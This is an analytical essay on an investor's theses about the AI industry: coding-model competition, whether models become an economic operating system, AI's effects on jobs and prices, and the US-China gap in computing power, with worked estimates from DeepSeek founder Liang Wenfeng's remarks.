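An early start has not kept rivals away either. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 came second only to Claude Opus 4.8 on three coding benchmarks with tasks lasting several hours, according to the June newsletter. The Information's *Why Google Is Overhauling Its AI Coding Team, OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip* (2026) reports that Google was overhauling its coding team that month, and Microsoft has prepared a new coding model in what The Information calls a comeback attempt. SpaceX bought Cursor, and its AI business then developed an agent with Cursor's help. The companies have converged after all, as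 Li predicted in the fifth report, but on Anthropic's business instead of Google's.

### An operating system for the economy

In the ninth report Li also argued that models are becoming an operating system for the economy. The owner of an operating system controls the layer on which other software runs, so it can charge for access, favour its own products and copy the best ideas of companies that build on it. If models come to play this role, most of the profit from AI will go to a few laboratories. Shixiang's investment strategy depends on this outcome.

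Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's platform for AI developers, makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. Start-ups are racing to build harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task. Kilpatrick expects models to be able to do this work themselves in about 12 months. He works for a company that sells models, but his account fits what happened to Cursor, the most successful company built on other companies' models, which now belongs to a group that trains its own.

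Dubach (2025), in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, expects the reverse. He argues that competing models fight a price war, and the value goes to applications, to whoever holds the customer relationship, and to companies that own several layers at once. His argument depends on how easily customers can switch models. A company that changes its computers' operating system must replace or rewrite much of its software, while a company that changes its model may need only to adjust some instructions and repeat its tests. As long as that is true, a model is more like an electricity supplier than like Windows. If Li's forecast about online learning comes true, his case for the model as an operating system is stronger, because a model that had spent a year learning one company's habits would be expensive to replace.

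### Buying the fastest improvement

Li's rule for investors is to buy where the technology is improving fastest. He reasons that current revenue understates the value of a product that will soon do much more. Anthropic is a good example. It had $4.5 billion of recurring revenue in July 2025 and raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September. By the following February, when it raised more at $380 billion, investors who bought in September had doubled their money on paper.

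The rule does not identify the winner in advance. In the December episode, Li recommended a portfolio over a bet on one company because the technology was shifting too quickly. The model AGI portfolio of August 2025 follows the same principle, but F4 Fund gives no weights for it, so nobody can calculate its return. In the all-pay auction, spreading money across the contestants protects an investor from choosing the wrong one, but not from the contestants together spending more than the prize is worth.

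Stock market investors shared that worry in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall to doubts about financing and about returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

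The technology was not slowing down. OpenAI published its record of accelerating pretraining that month. An investor who followed Li's rule by buying shares in listed chip makers would have been right about the technology but still lost money, because the rule doesn't account for price. This problem can take longer to show at unlisted companies, whose valuations change only when they raise money. DeepSeek's reported valuation rose by about three-quarters between its two funding rounds of 2026, and the second became public while chip shares were falling.

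Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* had treated the two questions separately a year earlier, in December 2025. It forecast that data centres and AGI would be delayed while AI use rose relentlessly. The revenue figures support the forecast of rising use. Li's talk of war makes less allowance for such a mixed result, in which AI companies gain customers but their shareholders still do badly.

### Jobs and prices

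Li warns that AI will eliminate white-collar jobs and push prices down. In December 2025 he thought it very likely that existing methods could make models smarter than the great majority of white-collar workers. He said that whether companies then replace those workers depends on whether AI is cheaper, and that the cost of AI is essentially the cost of electricity. Prices could fall because services would cost less to produce and because people who had lost their salaries would buy less.

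Electricity is only part of the cost, though. If each attempt at a task costs c to run and r to review, and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one acceptable result is

(c + r) / p

and a company saves money only if this is less than it would pay a person. Willison's 52-minute session would have cost $23.28 at list prices. Suppose that a reviewer's time costs $60 per attempt and that half of all attempts succeed. An acceptable result then costs about $167, and free computing would bring this down only to $120. Jobs are at more risk where checking is cheap, which is the same condition that made coding the first target.

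Even in coding, the most automated companies still employ people. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In November 2026, on a podcast titled "Coding is solved", Willison (2026) said that experienced engineers were still needed to judge what is possible, what is worth building and what the trade-offs are. This is less reassuring for beginners, who used to develop that judgement by writing the code.

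AI has had little effect across the economy so far. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 per cent of American employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. AI can hardly have caused mass unemployment yet when most companies do not use it and most of those surveyed report no effect on profits.

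In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the stock market boom. For now, then, AI is adding to demand, which tends to push prices up. If Li is right about jobs, employment should fall first in the computing and publishing firms that already use AI most, while their output rises.

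## His views on the US-China model race

Most of what Li has said publicly about Chinese laboratories comes from the AGI-Next panel of January 2026, which he moderated, making only a few remarks of his own. He called Anthropic a great inspiration for China for concentrating on business customers, coding and agents while its rivals tried to do everything. He also said that model companies had been so busy catching up in general abilities that they may have neglected exploration, and that he expected Zhipu and Qwen to have their own "Claude moments" in 2026. He asked for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry, so that young researchers could use GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for three to five years. He hoped this would produce a Chinese Ilya Sutskever, the researcher who co-founded OpenAI, or three to five of them in ChinaTalk's version. In Geopolitechs' translation,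 he also asked for patience.

Li's only recorded remarks on basic research and on who turns research into products are questions, which he did not answer himself. He asked Yao Shunyu how research culture differs between Chinese and American laboratories, and asked Lin Junyang whether general-purpose agents were an opportunity for start-ups or would end up with the model companies.

### Copying Anthropic

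Li may have had a small part in Zhipu's decision to specialise in coding. According to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang Jie said that Li came to talk with Zhipu when it was looking for a new direction, after DeepSeek had in effect ended the contest over chatbots. Tang found the conversation inspiring, and his team then argued for many nights before betting on coding. He did not say that Li had recommended coding, and he gave some of the credit to luck. GLM-5.2's results on coding tests suggest that the bet succeeded technically.

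A Chinese lab could copy Anthropic's focus on coding more easily than it could find similar customers. Yao explained why businesses pay so much for the best model with the example of an engineer who has ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so he has to watch over all of them. Many Americans therefore pay $200 a month for the best model, even though a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. Yao thought it very difficult to build such a business purely within China, where companies are less willing to pay. Lin said coding customers in the United States used tokens on a scale not yet seen in China.

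A Chinese laboratory that follows Anthropic's example therefore has to sell abroad, to customers who want the strongest model, or find another source of demand. Yao planned to serve Tencent itself first. A firm with 100,000 employees can collect data from real work, while a start-up such as Anthropic has to buy much of its data from a few vendors. This plan solves the data problem but brings in no outside revenue.

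### The closed-door session on DeepSeek

On 26 January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Li brought researchers, investors and practitioners together in Beijing to discuss the company. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025) names him as the organiser and says dozens attended. The Low Down's *Why big techs didn't use the DeepSeek approach* also names him but puts attendance at "more than 10 people". The participants published a summary that does not identify the speakers, and a notice in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* says the summary represents no individual's or institution's position, so none of its arguments can be attributed to Li.

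The participants compared AI progress to a step function, which stays flat and then jumps. A pioneer has to train many models to find the next step, while a follower knows that the step exists and roughly what the result looks like. The participants estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the computing power. This saving comes mainly from skipping failed experiments, rather than from better engineering. If a pioneer runs ten large experiments and one succeeds, a follower that repeats only the successful one saves 90 per cent.

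They thought R1 had been a fairly easy target, because reasoning models did not need a very different architecture. They thought it showed that China was three to nine months behind the United States, rather than the two years outsiders had assumed. But they did not expect China to take the lead by following others at low cost. Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, gives quick results but narrows the range of what the new model produces, and they doubted that a laboratory could overtake OpenAI that way. They said China was still reproducing known solutions, and the next contest would be to propose an idea as important as reasoning. The summary's title reflects this view by putting vision above technology.

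They also expected exploration to need a minimum number of GPUs. A laboratory with 10,000 may not do much better than one with 1,000, but with only 100, each trial takes too long. Methods that save computing power on 2,000 GPUs may fail on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more, so a laboratory skilled at working with few chips would still have a lot to learn if it got many.

The translations differ on computing power in the long run. In ChinaTalk's version, questions about it will remain, while in The Low Down's it will not be a limiting factor. ChinaTalk's version fits the rest of the summary better, since the participants insisted that explorers would need more computing power. They also said that closed laboratories can copy what open ones publish to cut their own costs. If DeepSeek publishes a method that makes training three times cheaper, OpenAI can use it too, and the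 ratio between their costs stays the same.

### Could a Chinese company lead?

Li's last question at AGI-Next was how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years, and what it would take for China to go from follower to leader.

Yao thought the probability "quite high". Once someone has discovered a method, he said, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he attached conditions. China might have to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and develop the software to go with the chips. It needed business customers who would pay, or companies that could compete for such customers abroad. Above all, it needed more people willing to try unproven ideas. Earlier, when Li asked which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao had named OpenAI.

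Lin called it a dangerous question. He said American computing power exceeded China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that companies such as OpenAI put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its computing power to meet existing commitments. Scarcity did force Chinese teams to design algorithms and hardware together, but he had already missed one chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still use the same basic architecture by then, and he did not dare to commit himself. The basic architecture did stay the same. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20 per cent, and called that very optimistic. He was speaking for himself and about the leading company, although Wallstreetcn's summary presents his estimate as an industry consensus about leading new paradigms.

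Yao and Lin may disagree less than they seem to. If Yao's three conditions were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22 per cent.

Tang had been gloomier in his keynote. He said the success of China's open models made people feel good, but the best American models were mostly closed, and the gap might still be widening. Geopolitechs reports the last remark more mildly, saying the gap "may not have narrowed". On the panel, Tang put his hopes in a younger generation that takes risks, a better business environment and persistence. Yang Qiang expected China to do well in consumer products first, as it had with WeChat.

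### Liang Wenfeng on computing power

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave the simplest explanation of the gap when he spoke to investors in May 2026 (on the 20th, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*). A transcript leaked on 23 July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but the company suspended its second funding round after the leak, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That suggests the transcript is broadly genuine, though its wording may be unreliable.

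According to Zhang Yushuo, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said that all the differences in talent, models and applications stemmed from computing power. DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders with about a twentieth of their computing power, and aimed to cut the gap to three to six months. (Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, puts the present gap at six to 18 months.) DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The largest American models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while China's best used tens of billions. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all the new money on computing.

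Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens. With 800 billion parameters and an assumed 30 trillion tokens, that is 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If each of 20,000 GPUs performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about seven months. DeepSeek could perhaps complete one such run, but only by stopping its experiments and its service to users during that time. Liang was presumably counting everything around the final run, which was also a pioneer's main expense according to the closed-door session.

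Liang's other answers weaken the claim that computing power explains everything. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that the shortage of expertly labelled training data is mainly a matter of time, because American companies started earlier, and that neither money nor chips would speed up the work. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He also says that research on continual learning needs ideas and very few chips. Li's appeal for more GPUs makes most sense at the next stage, when a laboratory has to test whether a promising idea works in a large model.

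Liang also complained that China had far too many companies building foundation models, while America had about three. He expected three or four of the Chinese companies to survive. If ten laboratories with equal numbers of chips consolidated into four equal ones, each would have two and a half times as many chips without China importing any more.

Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to stress what money can buy. But he also put in 20 billion yuan himself, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says it is hard to doubt the conviction of someone who has invested so much of his own wealth. Shixiang invested in the same round, so Li now has a financial interest in Liang closing the gap.

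### What efficiency can make up for

Liang's figures can be checked against one of Li's. At AGI-Next Li said that computing power at each leading company was growing about tenfold a year. If a leader's computing power grows G-fold a year, and a follower has 1/r as much and uses it equally well, the follower's lag in months is

L = 12 × ln r / ln G

With r = 20 and G = 10, the lag is about 16 months, in the middle of Liang's range. On these numbers, DeepSeek is level with where an American leader was at the same computing power, and its celebrated efficiency has not narrowed the gap. The result depends heavily on G. If computing power grows only fivefold a year, the expected lag is 22 months, and DeepSeek has made up four to ten of those months.

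If a follower needs only a tenth as much computing power, the figure from the closed-door session, then having a twentieth as much leaves it effectively short by a factor of two. With G = 10, its lag falls to under four months, close to the most optimistic recent estimate. Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports a view from June 2026 that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models. The tenfold reduction in computing needs may well apply to abilities that American companies have already released and others can imitate, while Liang was thinking of what their largest models can do. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models understates the gap. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek enough to prompt its first fundraising.

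Chinese open-weight models were nevertheless strong in late 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to them, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). On Amazon's own test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent. In August, Shao and Graylin asked in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (2026) whether the real contest was now between open and closed models.

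American companies are using the Chinese models too. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor in a report of 20 November, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. The models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Participants in Li's session had predicted that an open model with 95 per cent of a closed one's ability would win customers if the closed one cost too much. But anyone can run a downloaded model without paying its developer, so wide use brings in little money to develop the next one. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more, a tiny fraction of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

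Investors have made up some of the difference. Fan and Li reported that in July DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan in its second round. It eventually raised about ten times that, or $15 billion, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). Its two rounds total roughly $22 billion, about a fifth of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in a single round. That gap is much smaller than the twentyfold gap in computing power that Liang described in May. DeepSeek probably now has more trouble getting chips than raising money.

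Washington has made that harder. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot is among the most efficient laboratories in China, so its forecast is some evidence against the idea that efficiency can replace chips, although the company has reason to exaggerate the damage. Huawei might replace some of the lost computing power.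 Liang considered its newest systems comparable to Nvidia's in price and performance, and said the main constraint was how many Huawei could make.

The rule will help to show how far efficiency can compensate for a shortage of computing power. On Liang's figures and Li's growth rate, a gap of three to six months would require DeepSeek to get six to eleven times as much out of each chip as the American leaders do. If the gap shrinks to that size on new, unpublished tests while the American leaders still have about 20 times as much computing power, efficiency can make up for most of the shortage. The comparison would have to leave out models distilled from American ones, because their developers draw on American computing power indirectly. If a Chinese laboratory were the first to introduce the next method as important as reasoning, that would be even stronger evidence. If Chinese releases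 slow down as rented chips disappear, and the gap grows roughly as the rule predicts, Liang is right that computing power decides the race.
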